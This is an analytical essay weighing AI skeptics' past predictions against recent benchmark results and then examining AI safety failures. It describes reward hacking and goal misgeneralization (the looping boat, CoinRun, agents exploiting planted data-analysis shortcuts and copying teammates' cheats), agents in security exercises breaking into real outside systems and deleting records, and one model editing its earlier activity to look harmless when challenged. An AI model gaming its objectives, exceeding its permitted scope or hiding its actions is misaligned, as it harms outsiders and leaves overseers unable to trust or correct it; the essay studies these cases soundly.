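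Chollet's team released a harder version of ARC-AGI in March 2025. A year later, The Decoder reported that both versions were effectively saturated, with top scores so high that the puzzles no longer distinguished the leading systems. The team then released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the controls and the goal. Every leading model scored below 1%, which the creators took as a sign of how far AI remained from humanlike adaptability. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had a score of 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

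ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory handling, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In this second set-up, at the highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels. This is a demanding comparison because ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median only of those who finished each level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, which it thought would need far more exploration.

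Marcus criticised the Breakout system for coping only with situations it had practised heavily. That criticism does not fit GPT-6 Astra, which worked out games it had never seen. These games are simple, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says that completing them doesn't amount to general AI. But a score below 1% had looked like evidence that models were far from completing them, and that gap closed in about six months.

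### The canaries in 2026

Etzioni told Stanford HAI in 2020 that if his "canaries", or warning signs of advanced AI, didn't fall, the danger would remain hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries out". Not all of them have fallen, and people can reasonably disagree about how many have.

AI systems have clearly passed Etzioni's limited Turing test, and had arguably passed it when he proposed it. His example was Alexa's failure to say whether the trophy or the bag was too large, and the trophy is the first of Levesque's original Winograd schemas. Systems had reached 90% on those schemas in November 2019, three months before Etzioni's article. He had tested a household product rather than the best system available, which makes it easy to miss a warning. Language models also do well on the SAT, which he had named as his opening question in a careful Turing test.

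Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but only within areas their operators have prepared for, which falls short of driving as well as a person in every situation. Language models can interview a patient in writing and weigh complications, though doctors still make most of the decisions.

The canary that Etzioni and Etchemendy both thought most important, a machine that formulates its own learning problems, is the hardest to judge. AI agents now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research, which covers much of the work that Etzioni said people had to do for machines. But people still choose the larger aims, so someone could still argue that this canary is alive. Etzioni promised "ample time" after a canary collapsed, but this one is weakening gradually, so there is no clear date from which to count that time.

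### Paid work and open problems

The puzzles and questions so far are all artificial, and a developer can train a model on similar ones. Two other kinds of evidence are harder to explain by such training.

In October 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The index is close to what Kocijan and colleagues had asked for in 2022, a varied set of new tasks with instructions and no simple answer key. At first, the best agent met the standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models. The skeptics can point out that the best AI still falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. But the top score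 rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, and anyone who took the 2.5% to mean that such work was decades away would have been badly wrong.

Mathematics rules out shortcuts almost completely. BERT could score 77% on a test of arguments because certain words were correlated with the right answers. Nobody knew a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, so OpenAI's models could not have found the answer in a cue or copied it from their training text. Lean rejects a proof if any step fails to follow. The models could still have proved a slightly different statement from the intended one, but mathematicians can check for that by reading the statement. The result is also important to mathematics, because it implies two other central conjectures.

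None of this shows that the models understand mathematics as a mathematician does. Kocijan and colleagues observed that AI makes more mistakes about concrete things than about abstractions, and is more likely to say something foolish about a pot falling off a counter than about whether machines can be conscious. Mitchell's second fallacy supports this, since tasks that are hard for people may be easy for machines. A system that proves a famous conjecture could still fail at ordinary tasks in a kitchen. But the skeptics had inferred that systems without ordinary understanding could not do the most difficult intellectual work, and the models did such work before they had that understanding.

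### Unintended rules

Language models still use shortcuts, and the best evidence comes from Mitchell's own group. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 relatively easy puzzles that each test one simple idea, such as inside and outside. They asked the models for the rule behind each answer as well as the answer itself, then judged whether the rule used the intended idea.

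In one puzzle, the answer is the middle colour in a row. The models receive each grid as a table of numbers, with an arbitrary number for each colour, and Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by taking the second smallest of the rarest colour numbers. A person looking at the picture would not think to sort the colours by number. The rule is a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because it fits the examples but would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

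With text input and a Python tool, o3 got 75.6% of the puzzles right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Without those answers, o3's score falls to about 55% and people's to about 68%. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not classify the rules behind another 19% of people's correct answers, because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, people's score would fall to about 54% and the gap would vanish. That is very unlikely, but the gap could well be smaller than it looks. The people also saw pictures while the models read numbers, and nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would fall for similar patterns.

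The test score overstated o3's ability with text, but when Beger and colleagues gave it pictures, the score understated its ability, as the hidden-treat test had done for dogs. With pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, often because it got the size of the grid wrong. All three models date from 2025, and Beger and colleagues did not test newer ones.

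Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program to generate puzzles of this kind and tested more recent models on 1,600 new ones, which no model could have seen in training. Each puzzle has ten test grids instead of the usual one to three, so a rule that works by accident has more chances to fail. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

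If the best model's mistakes were spread at random over the grids, it would get all ten right on about

$$0.635^{10} \approx 1\%$$

of the puzzles. If it either had the right rule for a puzzle or didn't, the figure would be about 63%. The real one lies between them. On some puzzles a model has a rule that always works, while on many others it has one that works only for some grids, or applies a good rule carelessly. The models did best on ideas such as the centre of a grid and worst on counting, putting things in order and telling same from different. These are close to the relations between variables that Marcus thought neural networks would find hard.

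Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found that it grouped puzzles by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removing or moving them, even when the rules and scenes were quite different. So the models form some general ideas, though not always the ones the puzzle designers had in mind. The researchers tested only models with publicly available weights, which are some months behind the best.

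Models also still guess confidently, which can be seen as a shortcut to a good score, since many tests mark a wrong answer no lower than a blank. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they don't know. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%. This supports Marcus's long-standing complaint that such systems are fluent but unreliable. But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did so on only 11% and Gemini 4 Argon on 4%. Guessing is therefore not inevitable in a language model, and much of it must depend on how a company trains the model.

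### Scaling or hybrids

Nobody now disputes that AI can do most of what the skeptics said in 2018 it couldn't, but people disagree about why. Alexander and Gwern think the earlier networks failed because they were too small and had trained too little, and that scaling removed the failures. Marcus thinks scaling alone stopped producing gains, and that progress came from adding other things to the network.

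Marcus's explanation draws on a view he had stated by 2012. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), he quoted his own 2012 statement that deep learning would be "just one element in a very complicated ensemble of techniques", and called for hybrids of deep learning and symbolic AI. In a March 2022 essay, he argued that deep learning was hitting a wall. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he stood by nearly all of that essay. He counted using software to look up documents for a model as symbolic, and cited AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for geometry problems, as a hybrid success. In February 2025, he argued in Fortune that pure scaling had failed to produce general AI.

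Marcus has a good case on several points. Making models bigger did little on the first ARC puzzles, and progress came from a new kind of training. The Lean checker is a symbolic program of the sort he wanted. While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation to record the positions and lengths of objects and the moves that had to come next. In another set-up, where it could run code, it wrote maze solvers, planners and small libraries for particular games. In his 2001 book, Marcus distinguished networks that carry out symbol manipulation from networks that do without it, and predicted that the first kind would succeed.

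But the most important addition was reasoning training, and in 2022 Marcus doubted the idea behind it. Researchers had found that GPT-3 solved more problems when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Marcus passed the finding to Davis, who asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned step by step that a new cow takes nine months to be born, and answered nine months. Marcus took this as the same old weakness. Reasoning models do essentially what "Let's think step by step" asked for, after a great deal of training. The network produces these steps as text, without any rules or variables built in by a person.

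Beger and colleagues separated the two kinds of addition by running o3 at the same reasoning setting with and without a tool for running Python code.

| o3 on ConceptARC | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Grids as text | 77.1% | 75.6% |
| Grids as pictures | 5.6% | 29.2% |

Code helped a great deal with pictures, where o3 used it to find edges and colours that it couldn't detect reliably, but it didn't help at all with text. Three models without reasoning training scored much lower than the reasoning models. So a network without a symbolic tool matched human performance on these puzzles, probably because of its reasoning training.

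The results of Mondorf and colleagues show how much size contributes. The number in each model's name gives its parameters in billions.

| Model | Accuracy on the new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.5% |

Within each generation, the larger model did about two or two and a half times as well as the smaller one, which supports Alexander and Gwern. But the smaller model of the new generation did three times as well as the larger model of the old one. All four used reasoning, so better training of an ordinary network improved performance more than size did. This is closer to Rich Sutton's position, which favoured general methods of learning and search over built-in knowledge. It doesn't fit the claim that size solves everything or the claim that the missing ingredient was symbols.

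Part of the disagreement is about what "scaling" and "hybrid" mean. Marcus was largely right that scaling would not be enough if it means only making the network and its training text bigger. If it means putting more computation into general methods, including practice at reasoning, it has worked very well. A "hybrid" could be a network that uses a calculator or a proof checker, which is uncontroversial in the field, or one with symbolic machinery inside it, which none of these results required.

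If failures come from too little training, the remaining ones should keep shrinking, even in models without tools. Models should pass the film and novel tests at about the same time as they manage other work of similar difficulty, and confident guessing should become rare once companies train against it. If Marcus is right instead that the networks still lack a model of the world, taking away their tools should bring the old errors back. Progress should also stay concentrated in mathematics, code and puzzles, where a computer can check the answer and a model can practise millions of times, and lag wherever judging an answer takes understanding.

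The evidence so far favours the first prediction on tools and is mixed on the second. With OpenAI's memory handling, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 without running code, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The biggest achievements have come where answers are easy to check, as Marcus's view suggests. But scores have also risen very fast on the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judgment of varied work.

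Which view is right matters less to the skeptics' third step than it might seem. On the scaling view, the failures of the 2010s were temporary and never showed that general AI was far off. On Marcus's view, they showed that something was missing, but he never claimed to know how long it would take to find. He told Hoffmann that a better idea might come tomorrow or take a decade or more. If reasoning training and tools were the missing pieces, researchers supplied them within about seven years of his 2018 paper.

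The skeptics' predictions about timing have had mixed results. Mitchell was certain in 2018 that AI would not reach human level by the mid-2020s, and on a demanding definition she was right. ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not think that GPT-6 Astra has it. Davis's expectation that AI would not match people across the board within 50 years is still open, though it looks much bolder than it did in 2019. Chollet's claim that deep learning would never learn to program from any amount of data was wrong. The skeptics were more accurate when they said that a particular system was not yet general than when they used its failures to predict what later systems would be unable to do.

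## Can a system that takes shortcuts be dangerous?

The skeptics conclude that AI systems can't do great harm because they don't understand what they are doing. That conclusion can be wrong even if the skeptics were right about understanding, because AI can cause harm in at least three ways. People can rely on a system that makes bad mistakes, as when a self-driving car misses a pedestrian. A capable system can pursue an objective its designers didn't intend. And a person can deliberately use a capable system to hurt others.

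The skeptics accepted two of these dangers. Mitchell and Marcus had warned about misplaced trust, and Davis about misuse. People can misuse a system that understands nothing, because they supply the goal. By 2026 misuse was a routine problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The report covers only the cases Anthropic caught.

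Most of the skeptics denied that a machine would competently pursue the wrong objective with disastrous results. Mitchell thought such a machine was impossible, and Davis thought it was very unlikely. Safety researchers thought shortcuts were already a small example of this kind of failure.

### The boat that never finished

Their favourite example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to repeat those that earn more reward. The reward was the game's score, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect how well the agent raced.

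The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets over and over, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

Suppose, for illustration, that the course has 40 targets and that the boat hits three targets in each ten-second circle in the lagoon. After fourteen circles, or two minutes and twenty seconds, it has hit 42 targets, more than any boat that finished the race, and its lead grows with every further circle.

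Designers add points along the way because a beginner that gets a reward only at the finish line may never reach it by chance. As Google DeepMind (2020) explains with the same boat, such extra points can change which behaviour is best unless they have a particular form. Leaving aside the discount that these systems usually apply to later rewards, the bonus for moving from position $s$ to position $s'$ has to be

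$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ measures progress, such as the distance covered along the course. A boat that comes back to where it started has gained and lost the same amount of $\Phi$, so circling earns nothing. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who later disagreed about whether superintelligence was worth worrying about, had proved with Daishi Harada in 1999 that bonuses of this form leave the best behaviour unchanged. So in a racing game the problem has a neat solution. It requires a designer who can write down what progress is, which is easy for a race and very hard for running a company.

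Six months earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had set out the theory of this behaviour, which they called reward hacking, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example was an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If its designers notice that clean offices use a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The last case illustrates Goodhart's law, the economists' rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

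Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures have general causes and are not just mistakes by careless designers. An agent usually sees only part of the world, so its reward depends on what its sensors show. A more complicated agent has more strategies available, so one of them is more likely to exploit a flaw in the reward. They therefore expected the problem to become more common as agents improved, and noted that an agent "may need to be quite sophisticated" to hack its reward in a dangerous way. If so, it is unsurprising that reward hacking by the weak agents of 2016 was harmless. Their argument did not rely on superintelligence, and they thought invoking it could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

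### Two ways to learn the wrong thing

The classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag and the boat in the lagoon both found an easier way to get a good training signal than the one people intended. Training strengthens whatever produces that signal, whether or not the designer intended it. Safety researchers therefore read the skeptics' examples as evidence that people can train a system, see excellent scores and still not know what it has learned to do.

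But the two systems failed for different reasons. The boat's reward was wrong because circling earned more points than racing, so even a perfect learner would have circled. The horse classifier's labels were right, but its training pictures didn't distinguish "contains a horse" from "contains the tag", so better pictures would have helped.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied agents, rather than classifiers, that learn the wrong thing from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Such an agent scores badly on its reward once conditions change, whereas a reward-hacking agent scores well.

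### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the trained agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

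*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. In that study, a character that ignored the coin would still bump into it 55.5% of the time, because the coin is often in its path. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, and even that advantage might come from being good at staying alive. The raw score of about 59% is therefore misleading, because the agent had learned almost nothing about the coin.

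Langosco and colleagues also checked which wrong rule the agent had learned. Their training method uses two networks, one that chooses moves and another that estimates how many points each position will lead to. The estimating network gave the highest values to positions at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference. But when they made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, whereas an agent heading for the wall should have stopped there. So the estimating network had learned "reach the wall", the network that chose moves had learned "go right", and neither had learned "get the coin".

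In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, because it had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves.

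A skeptic could object that a program that runs right has no goals at all. Langosco and colleagues answer this with a definition that looks only at behaviour. Take the path $\tau$ that a program follows through a small grid, and compare how probable that path is for something heading towards one of the squares, $p_{\text{agt}}$, and for something that follows fixed responses without any target, $p_{\text{dev}}$. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that the path belongs to a goal-directed agent is

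$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

A program that walked efficiently to the square where the goal used to be scored 0.9999. One that had memorized a route, and got stuck when it started from a different square, scored 0.07. This definition doesn't require the program to understand or want anything, which removes one of the skeptics' usual objections. But it is hard to apply outside tiny worlds because the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable.

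The failure was also easy to fix. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent learned to find coins anywhere when its training coins were spread over the last fifth of each level. The levels already differed in thousands of other ways, but none of that variety helped. The experimenters knew to vary the coin's position because they had created the problem deliberately, whereas nobody noticed the copyright tag for almost a decade.

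### What the classifier lacks

The comparison between classifiers and agents is limited. When the horse classifier fails, it gives a wrong label, and any harm depends on what a person or another machine does with it, whereas the CoinRun agent keeps acting skilfully when it fails.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions will help if the agent blunders because it predicts poorly, but they can make things worse if its scoring is biased, because the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong result. Waiting for smarter systems is therefore sensible for the failures that the skeptics mostly talked about, but may be harmful for failures like the one in CoinRun.

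The classifier results support only part of the safety researchers' argument. They show that training can instill an unintended rule without anyone noticing, but not that such a rule will ever direct competent action. CoinRun shows both, but in a game so simple that the worst result was a missed coin. Langosco and colleagues wrote that the only risks from incompetent failures are accidents. But accidents can be very serious if people give an incompetent system enough responsibility.

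### Optional cheating in 2026

By 2026 companies were using language models as agents that write code and run experiments, so researchers could test whether capable systems still took shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven leading agents small data-analysis problems, each with a planted shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on a hidden one. The agents could solve most of the problems honestly, without the shortcut.

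In one problem, each record belongs to some source, for example a customer, and the number to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top} x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ is a list of 50 measurements, $\beta$ holds the weights a model can learn for them, and $b_e$ is an offset specific to customer $e$ that can't be predicted from the measurements. The same customers appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can skip the modelling and average each customer's earlier results. Suppose the offsets have a typical size of 3 and the noise a typical size of 1. A model that uses only the measurements can't get its error below $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.2$, while averaging gets close to 1. The hidden test contains only new customers, who have no earlier results to average.

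Prasad and colleagues ran each agent 180 times and had two AI models judge the results. The judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments at all, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A third AI judge, from a different developer, put the total at 59.5%. Reward hacking was most common on the customer problem (82.5%) and least common (16.3%) on a problem where the data were pure noise and the honest answer was that there was nothing to find.

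"Cheating" is a harsh word for some of this. In half the runs, the instructions were only to get the best score, and an analyst with returning customers would be right to use their past results. The other half are more telling because the instructions included a warning against this kind of overlap between training and test data. The rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning.

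The agents usually showed some awareness of what they were doing, but they often didn't question whether the shortcut was valid. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacked runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its hacked runs and submitted it anyway. These runs are the hardest to explain as a simple failure to understand the problem.

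Rates were very different in other tests. Prasad and colleagues saw no cheating when they first tested five agents on a more open-ended research task, even under pressure. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A Claude model had the highest rate in one of these studies and Claude models had the lowest in the other, so a single figure is not a reliable measure of a model's general tendency to cheat.

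The link to capability is clearer. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, the same kind of training that did most to overcome the skeptics' puzzles. They used eight settings, such as a sales job with a quota that the model could meet only by recording an invalid sale. In every pair, the further-trained model gamed its instructions more often, by between 32% and 170%. Part of the increase came from ability alone, as Amodei and colleagues had predicted ten years before, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to have a chance to cheat.

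An agent that follows the rules when working alone may also start breaking them after seeing other agents do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Of the agents working alone, 7% did so, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Adding an AI reviewer did not stop the spread. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This suggests that copying is not inevitable, though nobody yet knows which part of its training made the difference.

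### Four break-ins

These experiments took place in closed environments, but during 2026 several companies admitted that their agents had done similar things to outsiders. The clearest case of a benchmark shortcut that was itself harmful came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

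In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. In each, the model was taking part in a security exercise that required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The exercises lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

- Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that reached real machines, and went on to enter a security company's database.
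- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into an outside system and stopped when it realized that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic had described three of these as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Its researchers now said the models showed "biased reasoning", because they tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and "recklessness", because they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

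The evidence for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model pieces of what it had seen, without the rest of the exercise, and the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. They also restarted the model partway through the incident with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorized attacking the company.

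Anthropic's suggested explanation for the model's belief that it is in a simulation describes a shortcut. Many of the model's training exercises are simulations, so a model that concludes it is in one will usually be correct, just as a CoinRun agent that runs right will usually find the coin. However, Anthropic found no single cause. If training had been rewarding the biased reasoning, its rate should have risen during training, but it didn't.

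Anthropic had early versions of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and released the one without because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the released model had a median score of 4 for biased reasoning, while a version trained with a broader set of such exercises scored 2. As Etzioni's point about autonomy implied, a developer can evidently train a capable system to stop when a task is impossible, but Anthropic chose a version that was less likely to do so.

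### Poor judgment or the wrong objective

Marcus and Mitchell both recognized their old warnings in that summer's events. In August, Mitchell commented on separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took 19 actions outside their permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, she attributed the behaviour to the old problem of systems finding unexpected shortcuts. She objected to the phrase "going rogue" because people had built the agents to hack and then let them. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She thought deliberate misuse was the more immediate danger.

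Marcus discussed the OpenAI breach in a PBS News Hour interview on August 31 (published by Brangham and Norris). He said that the systems are "fundamentally not actually that smart", so nobody can tell them not to cause harm and expect them to understand. He blamed OpenAI for weak monitoring and wanted companies to be liable for the damage. He argued that the systems' lack of understanding makes them more dangerous, while the skeptics had concluded that it makes them less so. His argument is consistent with the advice he and Davis gave in 2019 to restrict what such systems may do, which companies had not followed.

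Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents had repeatedly chosen unauthorized routes when they looked useful. He said this was happening at several companies that had billions of dollars at stake in preventing it, which suggested to him that the problem was hard to solve.

The incidents fit both readings, and a simple model of the decision shows why. Let $q$ be the probability that an agent gives to its surroundings being real, $B$ the value it places on finishing its task and $H$ the weight it gives to harming outsiders. It carries on as long as

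$$q < \frac{B}{H}$$

An agent can therefore do wrong because it underestimates $q$, which is bad judgment, or because its $H$ is too small, which is a wrong objective. Someone who thinks breaking into a stranger's computer is a hundred times worse than failing an exercise should stop once there is a 1% chance that the computer is real. An agent that stops only at 90% is acting as though the break-in were barely worse than failing. Language models don't literally do this calculation, but the fresh copies' better judgment suggests that $q$ was too low during the incident. The model kept going after acknowledging possible harm, which suggests that $H$ was small, though its eventual stop suggests that $H$ wasn't zero.

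The direction of Mythos 5's errors favours the safety reading, because they kept allowing it to continue, whereas a merely clumsy reasoner should sometimes mistake a simulation for the real world and stop for no reason. But the fresh copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, and a person who had read it would also discount some odd signs. Opus 4.7's case looks more like the poor judgment that Marcus and Mitchell describe, since the model responded to evidence about permission.

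Anthropic found that the models in its four incidents never pursued anything beyond their assigned task and never tried to hide what they did. In the British tests, however, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless when a real person challenged it. None of the incidents came near a catastrophe. They are evidence against the claim that a system without humanlike understanding can't do serious damage by itself, but they don't show how much damage a more capable system would do.

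The two readings predict different things about later models. If the problem is bad judgment, it should shrink as models get better at working out where they are. If models give too little weight to harm, greater skill will make the remaining failures worse. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as an actual simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved in similarly harmful ways in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the test can't show what they would do to a real system.

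## What the skeptics say about catastrophic risk now

Marcus and Mitchell could treat the break-ins of 2026 as confirmation because both had long warned that people would give weak systems too much power. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, both have also returned to the separate question of whether AI could cause a catastrophe. So have other writers who used to doubt the danger: Douglas Hofstadter, the essayist Sarah Constantin and Steven Pinker.

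### Marcus and mediocre AI

In March 2023 Marcus signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He still did not share Bostrom's view. In an essay that month, titled "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", he wrote that language models still had little to do with general AI, and that he didn't see machines beyond human control as an immediate problem. He was worried about "MAI risk", or the risk from mediocre AI, meaning systems that are unreliable but have many users and wide access to the outside world.

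The skeptics argue that AI systems' poor understanding is a reason for calm. In this essay, it is half of the danger, and the other half is how widely companies deploy the systems. Making a model more reliable or keeping it away from bank accounts and power stations would reduce the risk, but waiting for general AI to come closer would not.

In *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, a TED talk from April, Marcus (2023) called for a global nonprofit organization to regulate AI. In an interview with Calcalist (2023), he predicted that some people would die after following false medical information, and that bots writing code without understanding security would leave holes in it. On May 16 he testified to the US Senate alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked for a national or international agency to govern AI, as Terra Daily reports. His opinion of the technology had not changed.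 Slides he showed a week later repeat his 2012 remark that deep learning is a better ladder, but that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon.

At the end of May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Marcus did not sign. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked why, if they believed this, signatories who were building general AI were working on it at all. In Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, from the same interview, he says only "I don't know" about extinction, but describes how people could use AI to cause mayhem in the markets, a government could wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel could escalate to nuclear war.

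The machines in that story don't understand or want anything, yet the story ends in civilization-scale harm. So by 2023 Marcus rejected the last step of the skeptics' argument as a general claim about catastrophe, though he still accepted something like it for a machine takeover.

Marcus defended that narrower claim in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the human species might not be here in five years. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and put his own estimate above 10% within a decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told Cooper, who had interviewed Coxon on television, not to worry about that scenario. He wrote that machines are not trying to take over the world, and he doesn't expect them to try soon. They are not superintelligent,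 though he presumes they eventually will be, and people might unplug them. Even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need a way to kill every last person, and he thinks nobody has explained one with any sophistication, including Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book he liked as a call to take AI risk seriously.

This is a chain of conditions, and some purely illustrative numbers show how it works. Suppose that superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, that such a machine has a 20% chance of wanting to take over, that people then have a 20% chance of failing to stop it, and that it then has a 10% chance of managing to kill everyone:

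$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02\%$$

That is one chance in 5,000. But if superintelligence will come eventually, the first number rises towards 100% as the years pass, which alone raises the total to 0.4%. The other numbers should rise too, because a machine much cleverer than people would be harder to unplug and better at finding a route. If each of the last two is 50%, the total is 5%. So the argument supports a calm view of 2030 much better than a calm view of the century.

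In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall took Marcus to mean that Coxon was too alarmist about dates but not implausible. In the passage Marshall quotes, however, Marcus applied the words "disconcerting (and plausible)" only to Coxon's account of how people at the two laboratories think. He said that Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do anytime soon.

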